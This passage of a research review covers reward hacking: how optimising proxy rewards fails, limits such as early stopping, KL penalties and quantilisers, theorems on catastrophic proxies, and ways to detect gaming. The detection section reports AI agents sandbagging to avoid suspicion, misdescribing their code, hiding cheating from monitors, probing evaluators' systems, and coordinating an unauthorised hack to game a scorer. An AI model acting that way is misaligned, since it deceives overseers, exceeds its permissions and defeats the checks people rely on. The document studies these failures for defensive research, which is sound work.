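The constant α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they fade. Both differ between the two methods. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion. If α is 1 and β is 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = 4.5 and returns to zero at d = 12.2.

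Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. For the question of what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's.

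Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so a safe KL limit for one method does not apply to the other.

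If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors, which arose as the search moved towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They expected no adversarial errors because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

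Kwa and colleagues later refined this explanation. They found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. If the errors had also been independent of quality, the gold score should have kept rising, so they think the more likely explanation is that answers with large errors tend to be worse. The gold-model experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want. It also used models from the GPT-3 generation, so the general shape of its curves is more useful today than the constants.

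### Sudden failures in more capable agents

The gold score declined smoothly, but some failures are abrupt. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable by enlarging their neural networks, training them for longer, or giving them finer control or better observations. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell sharply once the agents reached a certain level of capability.

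In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy was high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which briefly slowed the cars behind. Agents with larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could drive faster, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

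A designer who had tested only the small networks would have seen the proxy and the goal improve together. Checking the correlation between them would not have reliably revealed the problem either, since most of the proxies that failed were positively correlated with the true reward even after training. But greater capability does not always cause harm. In the Atari game, larger networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also got higher game scores, because they flew better.

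### Stopping early

The simplest safeguard is to save copies of the agent during training, have people judge them against the true objective, and keep the best one. This requires enough judgements to tell which copy is best. It is risky to judge only a few early copies and assume that the trend will continue, because performance on the true objective can drop sharply, as it did in the traffic simulation.

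Karwowski and colleagues show how to stop optimising safely without judging each copy. They tested proxies in grids, trees and randomly generated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Their proxies were mixtures of random rewards, so this figure does not estimate how often a reward written by a person will fail.

Their explanation treats each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. These points fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, and then along that side. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° from the proxy's, both rewards rise at first. Once the policy turns to follow a side, the proxy can keep rising while the true reward falls.

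Suppose the designer knows that the two directions differ by at most 30°. If a side forces the path to turn 45° away from the proxy's direction, the path is at most 75° from the true reward's direction, so the true reward still rises. If the path turns 70°, it may be 100° from the true reward's direction, and the true reward may fall. The limit is a turn of 60°, where the proxy rises at half its maximum rate. For a largest possible angle θ, the rule is to stop when

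increase in the proxy per unit of distance < sin θ × its maximum rate

This rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even though most of them would still be rising. Training stops too soon if the designer overestimates θ, while underestimating it removes the guarantee and can make the result as bad as training without a limit. Tracking how often a policy takes each action in each state also requires a lot of computation in large environments.

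### KL penalties

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual RLHF penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty is unreliable when errors have heavy tails. For example, the earlier error exceeds x with probability 1/x², so errors above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs and average 2,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves normally, raises its average score by about 20. Its KL divergence is 0.08, far below the 1.4 for choosing the best of ten outputs.

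When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reduce the divergence further by producing larger errors less often. If it produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, its average score again rises by 20 with a KL divergence of only 0.00015, but its outputs are hardly more useful than before. With a standard normal error, a divergence that small could raise the average error by at most 0.02.

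The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring text and found nothing that worked this way. Using their best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. The result is encouraging, but they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out heavy tails.

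To set the penalty, the designer needs to know roughly where the true score peaks, which again requires some trusted judgements. Too strong a penalty prevents real improvements, but training can go past the peak if the penalty is too weak.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

A KL penalty on actions can also stay small when the policy ends up in very different situations from the original policy. Suppose a delivery robot makes one unusual turn into a playground and then drives normally among the children. Almost all its actions match what the original policy would do in the same situations, but it spends the day somewhere the original policy rarely went.

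In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy by its correlation, r, with the true reward under a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy earns. They compare two policies by how often each visits a given state and takes a given action there.

Their penalty uses the χ² divergence, which squares the new frequency of each state-action pair, divides by the old frequency, adds up the results and subtracts 1. For both of the heavy-tailed policies above, the equivalent calculation gives about 100, although their KL divergences are tiny, so the penalty on rare behaviour cannot become negligible. In simulations of traffic, epidemics and blood glucose control, and in training a language model, this kind of penalty led to higher true reward than a penalty on actions.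 Using this penalty requires training another network to estimate the divergence.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent against the worst true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy. Let P be the increase in the proxy over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. The increase in the true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

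rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with P = 1 and χ² = 2 is certain to improve the true reward by at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. A more heavily optimised policy with P = 2 and χ² = 20 has a better proxy score, but the lower limit on its change in true reward is 1.6 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8, so it could be much worse than the base policy.

In five test environments, the method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The designer still has to choose r without seeing the true reward, perhaps by asking experts to judge a sample of ordinary behaviour. If r is really 0.6, the lower limit for the first policy is −0.2, and improvement is no longer guaranteed. A cautious choice of r avoids this but gives up some of the possible gain. The correlation provides no information about things the base policy never does, so the guarantee excludes them, including the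 new strategies that are often the reason for using an optimiser.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever value estimates disagree or human ratings vary. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that used simulated human ratings and included small grid worlds. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest, so it would miss an error that all the raters share, such as a preference for confident but false answers.

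### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits optimisation by choosing at random from the better ordinary actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

The designer starts with a source of ordinary plans, such as those of human traders, and ranks them by the proxy. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 1%, keeping the plans' original relative frequencies. If people choose plan a with probability D(a), the quantiliser chooses it with probability Q(a), which is at most D(a)/q. Suppose each plan causes some harm that the proxy ignores, and call it h(a). If h(a) is never negative, then

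expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)h(a)/q

Sampling from the top 1% therefore multiplies the expected harm of ordinary behaviour by at most 100. It reaches that limit only if all the harmful plans are in the top 1%.

Suppose an ordinary plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash that costs other people $1 billion, for an expected harm of $1,000. Suppose also that proxy scores follow a normal distribution and each standard deviation is worth $50,000 in profit. The table compares several values of q.

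| Plans kept | Average gain in profit | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Top 10% | $88,000 | $10,000 | $78,000 |
| Top 1% | $133,000 | $100,000 | $33,000 |
| Top 0.1% | $168,000 | $1,000,000 | −$832,000 |

Of these choices, the top 10% has the best guarantee. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% raises the profit by about a quarter but multiplies the limit on possible harm by ten. A maximiser has no such limit and might choose a plan that is certain to cause the crash.

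Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because choosing the best of n plans makes any one plan at most n times as likely. The best of 100 plans averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantiliser drawing from the top 1% averages 2.67, so the quantiliser scores slightly higher for the same limit on harm.

The limit applies to whole plans, so an agent that picked each action separately from the top 1% could make a harmful sequence of two actions 10,000 times as likely. Setting q also requires an estimate of how much harm ordinary behaviour does. That is difficult for rare disasters, since 10,000 harmless plans cannot rule out a crash rate of one in a million plans. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

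*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on a limit to how much the proxy underestimates plans. Suppose half of people's plans have a hidden cost of $1 million and half a hidden benefit of $1 million. Ordinary behaviour then does no harm on average, but the top 1% of plans by proxy score might contain only the costly ones.

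Carey tested quantilisers in three games with deliberately faulty proxies. The quantilisers achieved a higher true score than full optimisation in all three, but a quantiliser clearly beat imitation of the human players only in a game about a hopping robot, and only when it used the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two games, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Small data sets may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only about four games.

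### Choosing a limit

| Method | What the designer must know | Main cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with human checks | The true quality of several saved agents | Any gains available after the stopping point |
| Early stopping with an angle limit | The largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward | 10% to 44% of the reward, on average, in tests |
| KL penalty | Roughly where the true score peaks, and whether errors have heavy tails | Useful behaviour far from the original model |
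| χ² penalty or worst-case training | The correlation between the proxy and the true reward under ordinary behaviour | Strategies that ordinary behaviour never includes |
| Quantiliser | The expected harm of ordinary behaviour | The difference between a typical top plan and the best one |

The evidence for these drawbacks comes from different experiments, so it does not show which method is best. A designer who has many safe demonstrations but knows little about how the proxy fails could start with imitation or a mild quantiliser. A designer who can get frequent expert judgements can optimise further and stop when the experts' scores level off, even if the proxy score is still rising.

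## How accurate a proxy must be: what the theorems prove

Every limit on optimisation means giving up some performance, so a designer would rather have a proxy accurate enough to optimise without limits. Several theorems address how accurate such a proxy must be. Most are discouraging, but each rests on assumptions that may not hold for a particular task.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true one. A proxy r̂ is therefore hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

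J(π) > J(π′) under r̂, but J(π) < J(π′) under r*

A tie under either reward does not count as a conflict.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot picks which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. A set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy leads by at least 1, and counting the kitchen reduces that lead by at most 1, so the set is never worth less to the owner. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, it becomes hackable, because the attic alone then scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more to the owner.

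The two-room proxy also fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true objective. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true objective.

Skalse and colleagues studied environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can use any stochastic policy. They proved that in any such environment, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same return.

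The reason is that J is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each reward therefore has a direction in which it rises fastest, as in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. If the directions for the proxy and the true objective are only 10° apart, a small policy change at 85° to the proxy's direction and 95° to the true objective's raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. Such a change exists for any angle above zero, as long as the policy can move a little in every direction.

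Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because this set still allows small changes in every direction. Considering only policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic does not help either, for the same reason.

For any true objective and any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. They find one by gradually changing the true reward into another that reverses some of its rankings. Two policies must tie before their order flips, so the reward at the first such tie contradicts none of the original rankings. A designer choosing among ten finished controllers could in principle use such a proxy, but most learning algorithms adjust probabilities continuously and so do not choose from a finite list.

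Training on a hackable proxy will not necessarily go wrong, because the definition counts a conflict between any two policies, including ones that no learning algorithm would find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Its behaviour would score badly on a dishwashing proxy and very well on the true objective, so the proxy counts as hackable even though it poses little danger.

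Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive. Their own standard, which compares the optimised policy only with a base policy, is easier to meet. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this standard and proves that, under the conditions of its theorem, optimising a repaired proxy cannot give a lower true return than the base policy.

The stricter result still matters for narrow tasks, because a reward for washing dishes, for example, is almost certainly hackable with respect to everything else the owner cares about. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

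### Attributes the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies incomplete proxies, which include only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

One example is a website that recommends content. The true objective is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users have limited attention, the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

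| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher on the proxy.

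We can also see a possible remedy in the table. At the start, moving a little attention from diversity to revenue does far more good than harm, so the proxy is a good guide until all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can guarantee steady improvement by repeatedly updating the proxy to reward the attributes that matter most at the moment, provided the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the designer can respond. They also show that the problem disappears if the agent holds every omitted attribute constant, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes.

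A second theorem concerns how bad the result can get. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates it with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The true objective is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Happiness cannot exceed 4.32, however little beauty remains. Maximising happiness leaves a total of about 4.25 if beauty cannot fall below 0, about −0.7 if it can fall to −5, and about −96 if it can fall to −100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition under which the loss has no limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

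Neth points out that an attribute may not be able to fall indefinitely. If the minimum is 0 and the agent maximises happiness, the world's total value rises from 4 to 4.25 when it starts with 2 of each attribute, but falls from 6 to 4.25 when it starts with 3 of each. The general condition also excludes any true objective with a limit to how bad things can get, although optimising a proxy can still do harm in those cases. Omitting an attribute can even be harmless. For example, if the true objective is x + 2y, neither x nor y can be negative, and their sum can be at most 5, then maximising y alone leads to the best possible state.

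Neth also objects that many proxies leave out no attribute. Someone who does not know how to weigh two attributes might just add them, producing a proxy that includes both but with the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) responds by studying proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade them off differently.

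Such a proxy always leads to a state where raising one attribute means lowering another. Cross and colleagues proved that, if the attributes have limited ranges, some proxy of this kind will lead to the worst of these states. In their example, an agent buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Its designers trained it to increase both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it might still serve as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

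The loss depends on how wrong the proxy's weights are. In Neth's first example, the best possible total is 6.6. A proxy that gives happiness three times its proper weight leads to 3.9 units of happiness and 2.3 of beauty, for a total of 6.2. Beauty falls to zero, as it does when the proxy leaves it out, only once the weight on happiness reaches 19 times its proper value. Including every attribute therefore helps if the designer knows the weights roughly, but is not guaranteed to help otherwise.

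### One wrong state is enough

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are exactly right for almost every state of the world. People and the agent each rate every state between 0 and 1, and training limits the share of states they rate differently. The agent then grows more powerful until it almost always reaches the states it rates highest. Its ratings count as catastrophic if this lowers the expected value for people to that of the worst state.

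In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Turning a train slows it down, and turning both causes a crash.

| Train 1 | Train 2 | People's rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns | Turns | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Three of the four ratings are exactly right, yet the agent will aim for the crash. Cross and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of states, as long as people rate at least two of them differently and none as perfect. If training allows even one wrong rating, it allows some catastrophic proxy. A junction with 20 switches has about a million configurations, so with one wrong rating, more than 99.9999% of the ratings would still be correct. A test of 1,000 random configurations would have about a one in a thousand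 chance of including the one with the wrong rating.

The result is weaker if people consider some states perfect. Suppose they rated two straight trains at 1. Changing only the rating of the crash would then produce at most a tie, and the agent might choose either state. For the crash to be the only winner, the proxy must also rate the straight trains too low, so two of its four ratings must be wrong.

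In a world that varies continuously, a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how small the permitted error. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a very narrow spike to people's ratings at the worst state. Testing only that state would rule out a complete catastrophe but still allow outcomes almost as bad.

These theorems prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues describe their spiked proxy as unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Calculating the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which might make a narrow spike unlikely. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so this tendency does not yet give a usable probability.

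The theorems show that high average accuracy is not proof of safety. The designer also needs evidence about the states a powerful agent would seek out, or a limit on how strongly it seeks them.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must tell an agent about people's wishes. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes a proxy objective in advance, and the agent then learns exactly how its environment works and maximises the proxy.

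One example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could patch either loophole after discovering it, but there may be far too many loopholes to find in advance.

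Marklund and colleagues measure the information that the proxy carries about the true objective in bits. A designer who answers yes-or-no questions supplies at most one bit per answer. For the agent's expected true reward to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))] bits

The baseline, b, is the average true reward of an agent that maximises a goal unrelated to people's wishes, plus half the standard deviation. The attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.

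Suppose p is one in a million, V is 0.5 and b is 0.01. The part in square brackets is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33. The proxy therefore needs at least 2.3 million bits.

The bound grows as attainability falls because the designer has to prepare for many different situations. Suppose there are a million menus, each listing different outcomes, about one in a hundred of them safe. The agent will face only one menu, but the designer doesn't know which, so the proxy must tend to rank a safe outcome first on every menu. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per menu, and information about one menu doesn't help with the others.

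### Why the requirement might be prohibitive

The 2.3 million bits take up about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Collecting them through comparisons would take at least 2.3 million human answers, which is expensive but possible for a large company. The requirement becomes prohibitive only with much more extreme numbers.

Marklund and colleagues argue that such numbers are realistic. An outcome for a coding agent includes all its future prompts, data and logs, so describing one might take terabytes. Any particular outcome is also very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would have to list millions or billions of safe alternatives, and millions of terabytes is far too much to specify.

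This argument assumes that picking out a safe outcome takes about as much information as describing one in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes about seven bits, however long its full description. For the expression in square brackets to reach a terabyte with V at 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. Safe outcomes might be that rare if every arrangement of data counted as an outcome, but most of those arrangements would differ only in details nobody cares about.

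The theorem assumes that the reward for each outcome is independent of all the others, which rules out such similarities. Learning that one train crash is bad would not help an agent judge a crash at the next station. Real preferences have much more structure. For example, a single rule against crashes covers a huge number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, either the whole group is attainable or none of it is, so p does not change.

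The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that each group contains a million outcomes, and that every outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one outcome in a given group 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. With groups of 1,000 such outcomes, the bound is about 2,300 bits. Real cases probably lie between full dependence and full independence. A low bound would remove this argument that safety is impractical, but it would not prove that a short objective is safe.

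The theorem also assumes that people's wishes are unrelated to what is attainable. This is doubtful too, since people evolved on a planet with oxygen and want to keep breathing it. The theorem applies only to an objective fixed in advance, so it does not cover a designer who keeps correcting the agent.

### Gains from limited capability

Even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent does not optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They start with a set of policies that look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true objective. If some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others, then for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with at most that much information that improves on the starting point under some amount of optimisation pressure.

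The proof uses a proxy that adds a large amount of independent noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. Shifting the agent's choices slightly towards policies with high proxy scores favours good policies a little more often than bad ones, so the average true reward improves. If the agent optimises the proxy strongly, the noise can determine which policy it chooses.

The 20-switch junction shows a similar pattern. Suppose people's ratings of its million or so configurations are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The agent's ratings match people's except for one configuration that causes a crash, which people rate 0 and the agent rates 1. The agent chooses each configuration with probability proportional to e^(kr), where r is the agent's rating of that configuration and k measures optimisation pressure.

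| Optimisation pressure, k | Chance of the crash | Average rating by people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About one in a million | 0.45 |
| 10 | About one in 43,000 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.87 |
| 200 | More than 99.99% | Almost 0 |

An agent with k at 50 does almost as well as possible on average, but its 0.6% chance of a crash would be unacceptable on a real railway. Goldilocks' law concerns average value, so it does not guarantee that the chance of a disaster is tolerable. It also proves only that some beneficial level of pressure exists, so the designer still has to find that level, for example by stopping early and checking the results.

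### What counts as a catastrophe

These theorems use different standards of failure. A proxy can be hackable even if the agent trained on it does much good, because hackability depends only on how policies are ranked. Cross and colleagues reserve "catastrophic" on its own for the worst possible outcome. They also define partial catastrophes, in which people's expected value is at or below a chosen number η, but the definition does not specify which values of η would be serious.

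Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later proposed a scale with two reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a sequence of states that has nothing to do with their preferences and that a very short program can describe. For a number η between 0 and 1, an agent's performance V is η-catastrophic if

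V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

Suppose the baseline is 80 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 76 has undone 5% of the difference, and one that achieves 20 has undone 75%. Both do harm, but a robot that knocks over a vase would be much closer to the first case.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the scale with Minecraft, a block-building computer game. A player has spent years building a city and is about to bring in an AI assistant. Filling each of the world's billion cells with a random block would destroy the city and produce an orthogonal state. That is still far better than their example of the worst case, a city of giant spiders for a designer who is terrified of them. The scale therefore distinguishes an agent that destroys things while pursuing something else from one that sets out to cause harm.

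The new definition also affects how to read the bound on information. Marklund and colleagues previously defined catastrophe by what a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now call that approach problematic because its validity depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. The value of b in the bound also depends on what such an agent would achieve. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but a designer who wants to apply it has to estimate what such an agent would do to the world.

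## Detecting when a trained agent is gaming its measure

Honest work and gaming can both produce a high score, so a designer can't tell from the score alone whether a particular agent is gaming it. No theorem can settle this either, so somebody has to examine what the agent does.

### Comparing the score with a held-out measure

A designer can hold back a second measure of the same goal and use it only to check for gaming. Suppose a coding agent has to write a sorting function, and its reward is the share of ten visible tests that the function passes. A function that stores the ten correct answers and looks them up scores 100%, but it fails nearly all hidden tests with new lists. A genuine sorting function passes both sets. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) rewrites classic safety tasks from reinforcement learning as text for language models, and compares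 the reward the agent observes with a hidden objective.

A gap between a sorting agent's scores on the visible and hidden tests doesn't prove gaming, since the hidden tests may be harder. The trend over training is more informative. If the visible score keeps rising while the hidden one falls, the agent is probably learning something about the visible tests that has nothing to do with sorting.

The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the agent is honest either, because a held-out measure can share the reward's blind spot. The photograph of the cleaning robot's floor, for example, could not show dirt under the rug. A held-out measure also becomes less reliable the more a designer uses it to choose between agents. Suppose a designer trains 50 agents that each solve 60% of tasks, tests them all on the same 100 hidden tasks and keeps the best. The winner will score about 71% by luck alone, but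 would score about 60% on a fresh set of tasks.

### Reading the highest-scoring runs

Runs in which an agent games its measure tend to be among the highest-scoring. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, someone who reads 20 random transcripts has an 18% chance of seeing an example. If cheating also produces the best scores, the 20 highest-scoring transcripts may all show it.

This fails when the agent deliberately avoids top scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

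People who review an agent's work can also be misled by the agent's own account of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, who helps to build a benchmark of cheating, describes skimming runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had flagged. The model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest, so the grader seemed to be wrong. When peralice looked more closely, the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had described, and the difference mattered to what the code did.

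Nobody can read every transcript, so evaluators use language models to monitor them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this for tests in which a model must hack a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters while staying within a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as any shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or against the rules. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheats that people had already found.

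Missed cheats and false alarms both affect the measured rate of cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of runs, and the monitor misses a fifth of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. It will flag 8% + 1.8% = 9.8% of all runs, which is close to the true rate, but nearly one in five of the flagged runs will be honest. AISI treats its own figures as lower bounds, which is reasonable only if there are fewer false alarms than missed cheats.

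Asking the agent whether it cheated is even less reliable. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

### Tasks with no honest solution

A third method is to set a task that nobody can complete honestly. Any success then reveals a shortcut, so the designer doesn't have to judge individual runs. For example, the instructions could ask for a function that adds 20% tax to a price, while the test requires it to return £125 for an item costing £100. An agent can pass only by disobeying the instructions or interfering with the test.

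AISI ran such a test by accident when it misconfigured a task and made it impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Impossible tasks measure how an agent behaves under pressure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, lists evidence that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. The cheating rate on impossible tasks may therefore overstate how often an agent cheats on ordinary ones, and it does not show whether an agent takes shortcuts only to save time. The designer must also be certain that the task is impossible and that the agent could not reasonably think the test overrides the instructions.

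*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) covers some of the missing cases by planting loopholes in programming tasks that have honest solutions. A program can detect whether the agent used the planted loophole, which avoids the unreliability of human and AI judges, but it can't detect the use of other loopholes.

Gaming can also extend far beyond the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, found a cheat for the whole evaluation within four hours, and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

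### Measured rates

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models by the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

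| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and its users would need to know which scenario that was.

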